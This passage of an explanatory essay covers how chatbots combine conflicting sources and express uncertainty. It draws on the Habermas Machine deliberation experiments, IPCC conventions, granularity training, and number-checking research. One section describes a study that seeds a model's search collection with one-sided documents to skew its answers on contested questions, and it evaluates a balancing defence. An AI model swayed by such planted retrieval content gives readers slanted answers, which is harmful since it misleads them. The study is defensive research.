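Whether averaging probabilities is appropriate also depends on whether the experts used the same evidence. Suppose two experts start from even odds on whether a bridge is unsafe, and each ends up at 80%. If they relied on the same inspection report, 80% is the sensible combined figure. If each had separate evidence, the combined figure should be 94%, because each expert's evidence favours "unsafe" by four to one, and together the evidence favours it by 16 to one. A reader who sees only the average can't tell which figure is right.

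Even a good average can be the wrong basis for a decision, as with the four-metre flood wall. Some conflicting figures also come from the same estimate. The two histories that gave 15,000 and 1,500 casualties might differ because a copyist added a zero, and then the only way to resolve the conflict would be to find the error.

### A compromise is a proposal

When people want different things, no measurement can show that the middle position is right. If half a town wants its park open all night and the other half wants it locked at six, closing at ten is a proposal, and it becomes the town's position only if the residents accept it.

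In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, tested whether language models could write statements that a divided group would accept. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about reaching agreement through argument.

In the experiments, small groups of British residents considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One model drafted many possible group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system held a simulated election to choose which to show. The members ranked these drafts, wrote criticisms of the winner, and then ranked revised versions that the system produced.

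The researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups. In each group, one member received training, served as the mediator, and earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The groups preferred the system's statements 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. These mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system beats a skilled mediator.

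Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other, and it rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one such change in every five discussions. Agreement didn't rise when members only read one another's opinions, but it did in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the procedure matters more than the AI.

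By the researchers' measure, the system gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. People in the minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Ordinary summaries may treat minorities less well. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a study by Zhu and colleagues in which model-written summaries systematically underrepresented minority views.

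By the same measure, almost all the group statements lay somewhere between the members' opinions. The members read, criticised and voted on them, so the statements weren't invented compromises. The same text would be an invented compromise if a chatbot wrote it after reading five opinions online and reported it as what people think.

Members' approval doesn't make a statement true. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions could lead to an ill-informed statement. In a trial with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, the share who wanted to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. This shows a change in the participants' opinions, but it isn't evidence about whether crime would rise if the government imprisoned fewer people.

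### What the critics say about agreement

Several critics object to making agreement the goal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the design does not allow a discussion to end by finding that the two sides are irreconcilable. He adds that Habermas himself has called consensus "unattainable" and valued the openness to reaching it. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* complains that the designers settled, before anyone logged on, whether democracy should aim at consensus.

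In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra raises the more practical worry that the system might find wording everyone can sign while leaving the underlying dispute unchanged. The experiments didn't measure whether members came to understand or respect one another better.

Tessler and colleagues partly answer this by saying that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view, and that members may endorse it as a fair record of where they still disagree. So Palomo Hernández goes too far if he means that the system can only produce agreement on what to do. But Sætra's worry remains, because the system selects drafts by predicting how much people will like them. A vague draft could win because each side reads its own view into it, and approval ratings wouldn't reveal that. A better test would be to ask each member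 afterwards what the statement commits the group to.

A synthesis can instead show where or why people disagree. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, an online system in which people vote on one another's statements and software groups the voters by how they voted, to show where opinion divides. Flechtner favours what political theorists call meta-consensus, a shared understanding of why people disagree. Two residents might still disagree about the park while both accepting that people who live beside it care most about noise and people who work night shifts care most about a safe route home. A chatbot could usually report those concerns without proposing a compromise.

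The method of combining preferences also affects which compromise wins. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more influence. Researchers had tried an earlier system with two rules, one that weighed everybody equally and one that considered only the most dissatisfied member. Choosing between such rules is a political decision, so readers of a group statement should know which rule produced it.

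### Compromises written on request

*Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a compromise from a consensus. In its example, household members who disagree over whether to eat chicken, beef or lamb may reach a consensus that they want meat for dinner. They compromise if they eat chicken tonight and leave the beef and lamb for another day.

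The researchers gave Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, pairs of opposing views about whether a public place felt safe or welcoming. In one pair, a resident praised the neighbourhood's close ties and another found the local park intimidating in the evening and wanted cameras. One compromise the model generated was for volunteers to host evening activities in the park, which would use the ties the first resident valued and address the second resident's fear.

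A plain request often produced a proposal that favoured one side. The best method had a separate model score how closely the proposal matched each view in feeling, then asked Claude to revise it using the scores. Researchers then assigned each of fifty people a side and had them rate proposals from that side's standpoint. Each set contained two proposals from the feedback method, which raters chose first 37% and 40% of the time. A proposal made by step-by-step reasoning without feedback came first 18% of the time, and one from a plain request 5%.

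These ratings matter because the automatic measure of fairness is weak. It is the difference between the two similarity scores, so a proposal that ignored both residents equally would count as perfectly neutral. But the raters were role-playing, and people who use the park might judge differently. Nobody tested whether the proposals would work.

### Two institutions that do this for a living

The IPCC summarises thousands of climate studies and labels its conclusions. A confidence level, from very low to very high, reflects how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Where the IPCC can estimate a probability, it uses phrases with fixed meanings. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers tend to interpret these phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than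 the IPCC intends, and that printing the numbers beside the words helps.

The panel also sometimes declines to give a central figure. In 2013 it reported that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, but it gave no best estimate because different lines of evidence disagreed. In 2021, with better evidence, it gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. The midpoint of the 2013 range was also 3°C, but the panel was right not to offer it as a best estimate then, because the evidence didn't single it out.

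The IPCC's 2021 report put human-caused warming up to the 2010s at 1.07°C, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. The second decimal adds little information, but the range beside it keeps it from doing much harm.

Under Wikipedia's due weight rule, volunteers must cover viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, whatever the public believes. A serious minority view gets some space and is attributed to those who hold it, but the article on the Earth doesn't treat a flat Earth as plausible. The resulting coverage depends on which sources the volunteers consult, as the different national accounts of the Battle of Posada showed.

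Another Wikipedia rule forbids combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states, apart from routine arithmetic. This rules out invented compromises, but also well-argued, clearly labelled syntheses. The rule makes sense for an encyclopedia whose writers are mostly anonymous, because readers can't judge their expertise. The IPCC can offer its own judgments because it names its authors and publishes the reviewers' comments. A chatbot is free to synthesise like the IPCC, but it has to show how it reached its conclusion, because readers know as little about the judgment behind its answer as about an anonymous editor's.

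### What the label has to contain

Suppose the chatbot tells the doctor, "Studies show that the drug lowers blood pressure by about 20 points," but no study shows this. A label has five parts, and each prevents a particular mistake.

| The label states | A reader who isn't told this might |
|---|---|
| That the figure or position is the author's own | Cite the two studies for a result that neither found |
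| The inputs | Count two copies of one source as two sources |
| The method | Assume the weights were fair, or that a group had voted |
| The spread | Expect a fall of 20 points in every patient group |
| What would change it | Keep using the figure after someone has explained the gap |

With all five parts, the answer might read:

> One study found a fall of 10 points and another found a fall of 30, a gap far too large to be chance. The first used 10 mg a day and the second 30 mg, which may explain the difference, though neither study compared doses. If you need one number for planning, 20 is my midpoint, with both studies weighted equally. Neither study found a fall of 20, and the effect in your patients could be 10, 30 or something outside that range. Results from a trial comparing the two doses would replace my estimate.

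That is a lot to read. A shorter answer would be "10 points in one study and 30 in another, possibly because of the dose." It contains no synthesis, so it needs no label. Most doctors would find it more useful than the midpoint.

The label on a compromise between people needs the same parts. For the park, the chatbot would state that closing at ten is its own suggestion, that it read the letters of 12 residents and looked for a time both sides might tolerate, that three of the 12 would probably reject that time, and that a vote or a noise survey could change the suggestion.

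### Estimates built from assumptions

Sometimes there are no sources to combine, and a rough estimate is still useful. Suppose somebody asks how many disposable coffee cups a town of 50,000 people uses in a year. A chatbot could assume that 40% of them buy takeaway coffee, and that those who do buy two cups a week for 50 weeks:

50,000 × 0.4 × 2 × 50 = 2,000,000

The population is known, but the 40% and the two cups a week are guesses, and each could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If both were wrong by that much in the same direction, the total would be either 500,000 or 8 million, but this is unlikely if the errors are independent. If each guess has a 90% chance of being within a factor of two, the total has about a 90% chance of being within a factor of 2.7, or roughly 750,000 to 5 million (assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale).

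The answer "about 2 million cups, on these assumptions, and probably between 750,000 and 5 million" is legitimate even though nobody has counted the cups. Readers can replace any assumption, so someone who knows that customers average three cups a week can change the total to 3 million. An answer of "2,137,500 cups" would be false precision even if it came from the same kind of calculation, and readers couldn't correct it if the assumptions weren't stated.

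### Do labels survive?

One objection is that a careful label may protect only the first reader, because people drop labels when they pass a figure on. People dropped "potentially" from the Deloitte survey finding, and models often left out the limits stated in the medical papers they summarised.

Even so, it lets later readers check the coffee cup figure by going back to the original answer and finding the assumptions.

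The wording of an answer probably also affects what people keep when they repeat it. They can easily leave out a label in a separate sentence, but someone who copies "10 points in one study and 30 in another" is unlikely to turn it into 20 by accident. In "about 2 million", the word "about" gives part of the warning alongside the number. Researchers could test this by giving people different versions of an answer, asking them to pass it on in one sentence, and counting how often the range and the word "estimate" remain.

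Until someone does, a cautious author can assume that people will repeat the figure without its label, and consider whether it would then mislead them. Two million cups would still be a fair rough guess. A fall of 20 points would mislead every doctor who relied on it, so the answer should give the two results and leave out the midpoint.

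## What makes models answer more faithfully?

Researchers have tried to make models give less specific answers when they can't supply the details reliably, either by comparing several of a model's answers or by training it further. Other methods change how a model expresses uncertainty, check its numbers against a database, or change which documents it is given.

### What the guesses have in common

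In December 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, an American professor, was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. He was born on 1 December 1958, so only the year was right in these dates. The example comes from *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024), which introduced a way to test models at several levels of detail.

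Yona and colleagues built a set of 12,452 questions, most with two or three less specific answers besides the exact one. For an actor's birthplace, the accepted answers were Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. A reply counts as accurate if it matches any of them, and a more specific match scores higher for informativeness.

They also proposed response aggregation. Software sends the model the same question several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary, and then has a model identify what the answers have in common. For the three dates, that would be "1958". If the answers share nothing meaningful, the reply is "I don't know".

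Half of the ordinary answers from the medium version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, were wrong. Letting the model say "I don't know" reduced errors to a little over a third, but it then declined about 20% of the questions. With aggregation, errors fell by about as much and the model declined only 7%. About 20% of the replies produced with aggregation were correct but less specific, compared with 5% for the other methods.

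The method takes a lot of computation because the model has to write several answers and a combined one for each question. Some of the gain may come from lucky guesses, since coarse answers are easier to guess. For example, a model can say "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name.

### Training a model to stop at the year

In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) asked the repeated questions during training, so the finished model has to answer only once. They used the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 well-known people.

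For each question, researchers collected 20 answers from the model and looked for the most precise value that at least 16 of them supported. For example, if the answers gave different days but 18 of them gave the year as 1879, the value was 1879. The researchers rewrote the model's answers to state only that value, or "I don't know" if no value had enough support. They then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on a small set of these rewritten answers. A few examples of other kinds of fact, such as who founded a company, made up 5% of the training weight.

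To score the results, they needed a rule that rewards detail but makes guessing costly. For dates, the rule starts from a window of 1,000 years and measures how much the answer narrows it. A correct answer that narrows it to w years earns

log(1000/w) / log(1000 × 365)

A correct answer scores 1 for naming the day, 0.73 for the month, 0.54 for the year, 0.36 for the decade and 0.18 for the century. "I don't know" scores 0, and any wrong answer scores −1.

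Suppose a model is 30% sure of the day and 95% sure of the year. The expected scores are:

full date: 0.30 × 1 − 0.70 × 1 = −0.40

year only: 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.46

Answering with just the year is clearly better. With the same confidence in the year, the full date would be the better answer only if the model were more than about 73% sure of the day. A full date with the wrong day scores −1 even if the year is right, so a model can't guess the day and still be sure of credit for the year. This scoring gives "1879" its own score, which the threshold grading proposed by Kalai and colleagues did not.

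Oddly, the rule requires more confidence for vaguer answers. Stating a day is better than saying "I don't know" at anything above 50% confidence, but stating a year is better only above 65%, and a century only above 85%. This is because a vaguer answer earns less if it's right but loses just as much if it's wrong. Getting the century wrong is usually a worse error than getting the day wrong, and Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that a fixed penalty ignores such differences.

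The table shows the results for dates. The last column shows what the original model would have scored if every date more precise than a certain level had been shortened to that level. The level was chosen afterwards to give each model its best score, and was the century for LFM and the year for the others.

| Model | Right before training | Right after | Score before | Score after | Score with dates shortened |
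|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 14% | 56% | −0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% | 69% | −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% | 63% | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Accuracy rose by 9 to 42 percentage points. But accuracy alone is a poor guide, because a coarse answer counts as right here. Replacing every date LFM gave with just the century would have made 87% of its answers right, but readers would have learned almost nothing from them.

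The score is a fairer test, and by that measure training clearly beat shortening only for Ministral. For Gemma, the largest model, always giving just the year worked significantly better than training. Shortening had an advantage in this comparison because Ellinger and Groh chose the level after seeing the test results. It also requires predefined levels of precision, which many facts other than dates lack.

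The results for places were mixed. LFM and Qwen improved on both measures, while Gemma hardly changed. Ministral's accuracy fell from 44% to 32%, but its score rose because it made fewer errors. When Ellinger and Groh removed the penalty for wrong answers, all four trained models scored lower on places than the originals, so training helps there only if avoiding an error is worth some lost detail.

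Training also can't correct an error that a model makes consistently. The chemist Harold Urey was born in 1893, but all 20 of Gemma's answers about him gave the year as 1898, so the trained model did too. Its answer, "1898", is less falsely precise than the original model's "29 January 1898" but still wrong.

The models seem to have learned something more general than shortening dates. On three sets of questions about other subjects, all four gave coarser answers more often when the original model had been less confident. On questions about authors, spouses, owners and music labels, training improved more of the three smaller models' answers than it worsened, but the reverse was true for Gemma. In 916 of the 1,103 cases where Gemma's original answer was better, the original model had declined to answer and the trained model answered wrongly, so training meant to reduce guessing had led Gemma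 to guess in these cases.

### "Probably 10 March 1879"

A model can also keep the exact answer and express doubt about it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that this is often better than abstaining. They simulated a model that gets 75 of 100 questions right and has well-calibrated confidence, but is only moderately good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by abstaining, it would have to withhold 39 of its 75 right answers (52%).

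The simulated model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 71% of the time. Published methods mostly do so 70% to 85% of the time on realistic factual questions. Even at 85%, the model would have to withhold about 28% of its right answers. That share falls below 5% only when the model gives the right answer higher confidence 95% of the time.

Yona and colleagues want models to hedge uncertain answers in a way that matches their internal confidence, which they call faithful uncertainty. "I'm sure" should mean that the model would give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not certain" that it might well give a different one. A model could meet this standard without any way to check whether it is right, because the hedge only has to match how much its own answers vary. Current models fall well short of this standard and usually sound confident even when their answers vary.

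Several methods aim to make models express their uncertainty more faithfully. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) estimates a model's confidence in each answer, converts it to a phrase that conveys that confidence, using research on how people understand such phrases, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The phrase goes inside the sentence or after it, and the training is designed not to change the facts the model asserts. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses only prompts, so it works with models that outsiders can't retrain. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) pursues the same goal by rewarding models during training.

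Words of doubt, unlike coarser answers, can leave it unclear which part of an answer is uncertain. Ellinger and Groh give the example "probably March 10, 1879" for Einstein's birthday, which was March 14. "Probably" could refer to the day, the month or the year. Suppose 95 of 100 answers from a model say 1879, 80 of them say March 1879, and 30 give the 10th. "Probably" is then too weak for the year, about right for the month and too strong for the day. Someone who needs the year will check it unnecessarily, while someone who needs the day may rely on a date that is more likely wrong than right. "March 1879, but I'm not sure of the day" would serve both readers.

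People also disagree about what hedging words mean. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) notes that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably suggest 30% confidence or 70%. The paper describes a model trained to express confidence in words, using the average of people's interpretations as the standard. On one set of general questions, the trained model's wording was a better guide to its accuracy than the percentages from a standard method. But two readers may still interpret the same hedge differently, and an average hides that difference.

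Training a model to hedge well takes more than adding hedging phrases to its training examples. The right hedge depends on what the model knows, which can change during training. An example that says "I don't know" about a fact the model knows teaches it false doubt. A model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, instead of using its own confidence. Yona and colleagues list both problems as unsolved.

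They also propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations and treating a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis. This makes sense as a goal for training, but it could make a model look better than it is. If 25 of 100 answers are wrong and the model suitably hedges 20 of those 25, the hallucination rate falls to 5%, but readers still receive 25 wrong answers. The experiment on soft corrections showed that many readers miss mild wording.

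Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers, which may be one reason developers train models to give them. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can hedge only the uncertain part of an answer. It can flag one doubtful date in a long answer, or one line in a computer program, without slowing the reader down. That addresses users' annoyance with hedging, but not the problem of reward models that score a confidently stated error above a hedged one.

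Hedging doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently. If 20 out of 20 answers wrongly say that Urey was born in 1898, a faithful answer gives that date without a hedge.

### Numbers checked by a program

When the correct figure is in a database, an ordinary program can check the model's version before the reader sees it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes how an application could do this. Its example is the growth of the Philippine economy in 2024, which the World Bank put at 5.7%.

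The application retrieves the relevant entries from the database. Each entry lists an identification number, the quantity, the country, the year, the value and the unit. The model then writes its answer and attaches an entry's number to each figure it takes from the database. A separate program looks up the entry and compares its value with the figure in the answer. The screen shows a mark beside each figure that passes and a warning beside each one that fails. Figures without an entry number appear unmarked.

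The program that displays the answer adds the marks. If the model writes "verified" or a tick beside a number, that text has no effect on the check.

The owner of the database or the application decides how closely the figures have to match:

| Rule | What passes if the database has 5.7% |
|---|---|
| Exact | 5.7% |
| Rounded to a whole number | 6% |
| Within 10%, with a word such as "about" | "about 6%", but not "6%" |

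Another rule accepts different ways of writing the same amount, such as "5K" for 5,000. A hospital might insist on exact matches for drug doses, while a newspaper might allow approximations such as "about 5,000".

This catches invented and miscopied numbers, but as written it doesn't reliably catch false precision. The exact rule compares values, so "5.700%" would pass as equal to 5.7%. The rounding rule rounds both numbers before comparing them, so if it rounds to whole numbers, "6.4%" would also pass, because 6.4 and 5.7 both round to 6. An application could fix this by also limiting how many digits the model may display.

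The check also doesn't cover the sentence around the number. If the model attaches the 2024 entry to the sentence "growth in 2023 was 5.7%", the number still gets its mark because it matches the entry. Readers can see the entry's details by hovering over the mark, but many won't. Solatorio warns that people may take the marks as a guarantee of the whole answer, although the method doesn't check the model's reasoning or the accuracy of the database.

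When sources conflict, the method can expose an invented figure but can't show that the answer left one out. If a database held the two casualty figures for the battle, 15,000 and 1,500, an invented average of 8,250 would match neither and would get no mark. But "15,000" would get a mark even if the answer never mentioned the other figure, and the mark would make that undisclosed choice look more reliable.

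Solatorio proves that a figure can't get a mark unless it matches an entry under the chosen rule. The proof covers the checking program, but not how often models attach entry numbers. If a model omits them, correct figures appear unmarked and the system looks unreliable. The method also requires a suitable database, which exists for national statistics but not for most things people ask chatbots about.

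### Two for, two against, one neutral

A model that relies on search results can give a one-sided answer even if every document it reads is accurate. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 210 questions on 42 contested topics, such as whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription. They added factually supported but one-sided documents to the collection the model searched. At the highest level tested, the added documents made up an average of 19% of the collection's debate documents on each topic.

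A second model labelled each answer as for (+1), neutral (0) or against (−1), and the researchers averaged the labels. Their remedy starts with a small program that sorts the first 20 search results into documents for, against and neutral, then gives the answering model the two highest-ranked on each side and one neutral document. If any group has too few documents, the program searches further down, to the 50th result. The researchers also warn the model that the documents may be unbalanced and tell it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side even-handedly.

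| What the model received | Average with extra documents in favour | Average with extra documents against |
|---|---|---|
| First five results | +0.37 | −0.33 |
| First five results and the instruction | +0.26 | −0.29 |
| Balanced five | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Balanced five and the instruction | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of documents, which makes sense because an instruction can't supply arguments that are missing from the input. Choosing documents with varied content wasn't enough, though, because different arguments can all support the same side. When there were extra documents against, this method selected slightly fewer of them than the balancing rule did, but the answers still leaned against, at −0.15.

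The sorting took about 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time the model needed to write an answer. When nobody had tampered with the collection, the full method raised answers' coverage of the arguments, as rated automatically, from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, with little change in accuracy.

The sorting program makes mistakes, though. On a question about electronic voting machines, it put two documents in the "against" group because they were full of criticism, but both criticised online voting and supported the machines. The model therefore received four documents in favour and none against.

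An average near zero also doesn't prove that each answer was balanced, since answers that argued strongly for opposite sides could cancel out. The higher ratings for covering the arguments suggest that such canceling isn't the whole explanation.

A larger concern is that the method could make a settled issue look evenly split. Suppose somebody asks whether the measles vaccine causes autism. Of the first 20 results, 17 reject the link, two are neutral and one supports it, and another supporting result appears further down the list. The first five results would probably nearly all reject the link. The balancing rule would instead give the model two documents from each side and one neutral document, turning a 17-to-one split into an even one.

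The instruction is less of a problem than the quota. A model can weigh both sides even-handedly and still favor one, and the instruction calls for a balanced answer only if the question is "genuinely contested". But the prompt restricts the model to the documents provided, so it isn't supposed to use what it learned in training to judge whether the question is contested, and here the documents would suggest an even contest. By itself, the instruction moved the average by no more than 0.13, which also suggests that the quota is the main risk.

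Yang and colleagues used only contested questions, so their results don't show whether this happens. Their score wouldn't reveal it either. If the right answer to every question in a set were yes, a faithful system would score +1, and a method that pulled that score to zero would look like a success.

A better test would include settled questions and count how often the method weakened a correct answer. A system could also apply the quota only to questions of value. For questions of fact, it could choose documents in proportion to the evidence for each position, though it would first have to distinguish the two kinds of question.

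### What a user can ask for

Most chatbot users can't retrain the model or change its search system, but they can change the question. The simplest change is to ask for a rougher answer when the details are doubtful. Ellinger and Groh tested a prompt that included the sentence "If you are uncertain about finer details, give a broader answer rather than guessing." They also tested one that only told the model to say "IDK" if it wasn't certain. The table uses the same scoring rule as before.

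| Model | Dates: plain question | Dates: "IDK" allowed | Dates: broader answer allowed | Places: plain question | Places: "IDK" allowed | Places: broader answer allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −0.74 | −0.71 | −0.74 | −0.34 | −0.28 | −0.33 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.19 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

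The prompts did little for the small models, and one made Ministral worse. Gemma improved with both, and for places, asking for a broader answer worked better than any other method Ellinger and Groh tried on it, including training. In 2024, Yona and colleagues found that a similar request led PaLM 2 to give many more broad but correct answers. The large commercial chatbots may therefore respond well to such prompts, but neither study tested the current ones.

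A user can also do response aggregation by hand. Someone who needs a date can ask for it in three separate chats and keep only what the answers share, such as the year if only the day varies. The chats need to be separate because a model may repeat an earlier answer from the same chat. This method takes a minute or two, and it won't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

It helps to ask a model what its figure covers and to request a 90% range, though the range will probably be too narrow. Asking for a source helps only if the reader opens it. Solatorio cites research suggesting that people often assume a number with a citation matches its source, even when the model has misquoted the number.

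When sources may conflict, the user can ask the model to say who claims what and leave the conflict unresolved. This wording did best in the test on Vlad the Impaler's night attack. Asking "do the sources disagree, and about what?" is better than asking for "both sides", because a model asked for both sides may find a second side even when the question is settled. General requests for accuracy are less promising, since they made most of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested overstate research findings more often.

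All these requests can lead to over-hedging. A user who tells a chatbot to mention every uncertainty may get a warning on every line, even one that says Paris is the capital of France. The reader then cannot tell which warnings matter.

Developers can cause the same problem during training. Yona and colleagues warn that a model trained to refuse questions about obscure facts often becomes evasive about well-known ones too. They recommend that anyone who claims to have reduced errors also report how many correct answers the model stopped giving.

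Users can run a small version of that check by adding two questions to which they already know the answers, one easy and one obscure. If the model hedges on both in the same words, its hedging is little help in judging the other answers. Its hedges are more likely to be worth following up if it answers the easy question plainly and hedges on the obscure one.
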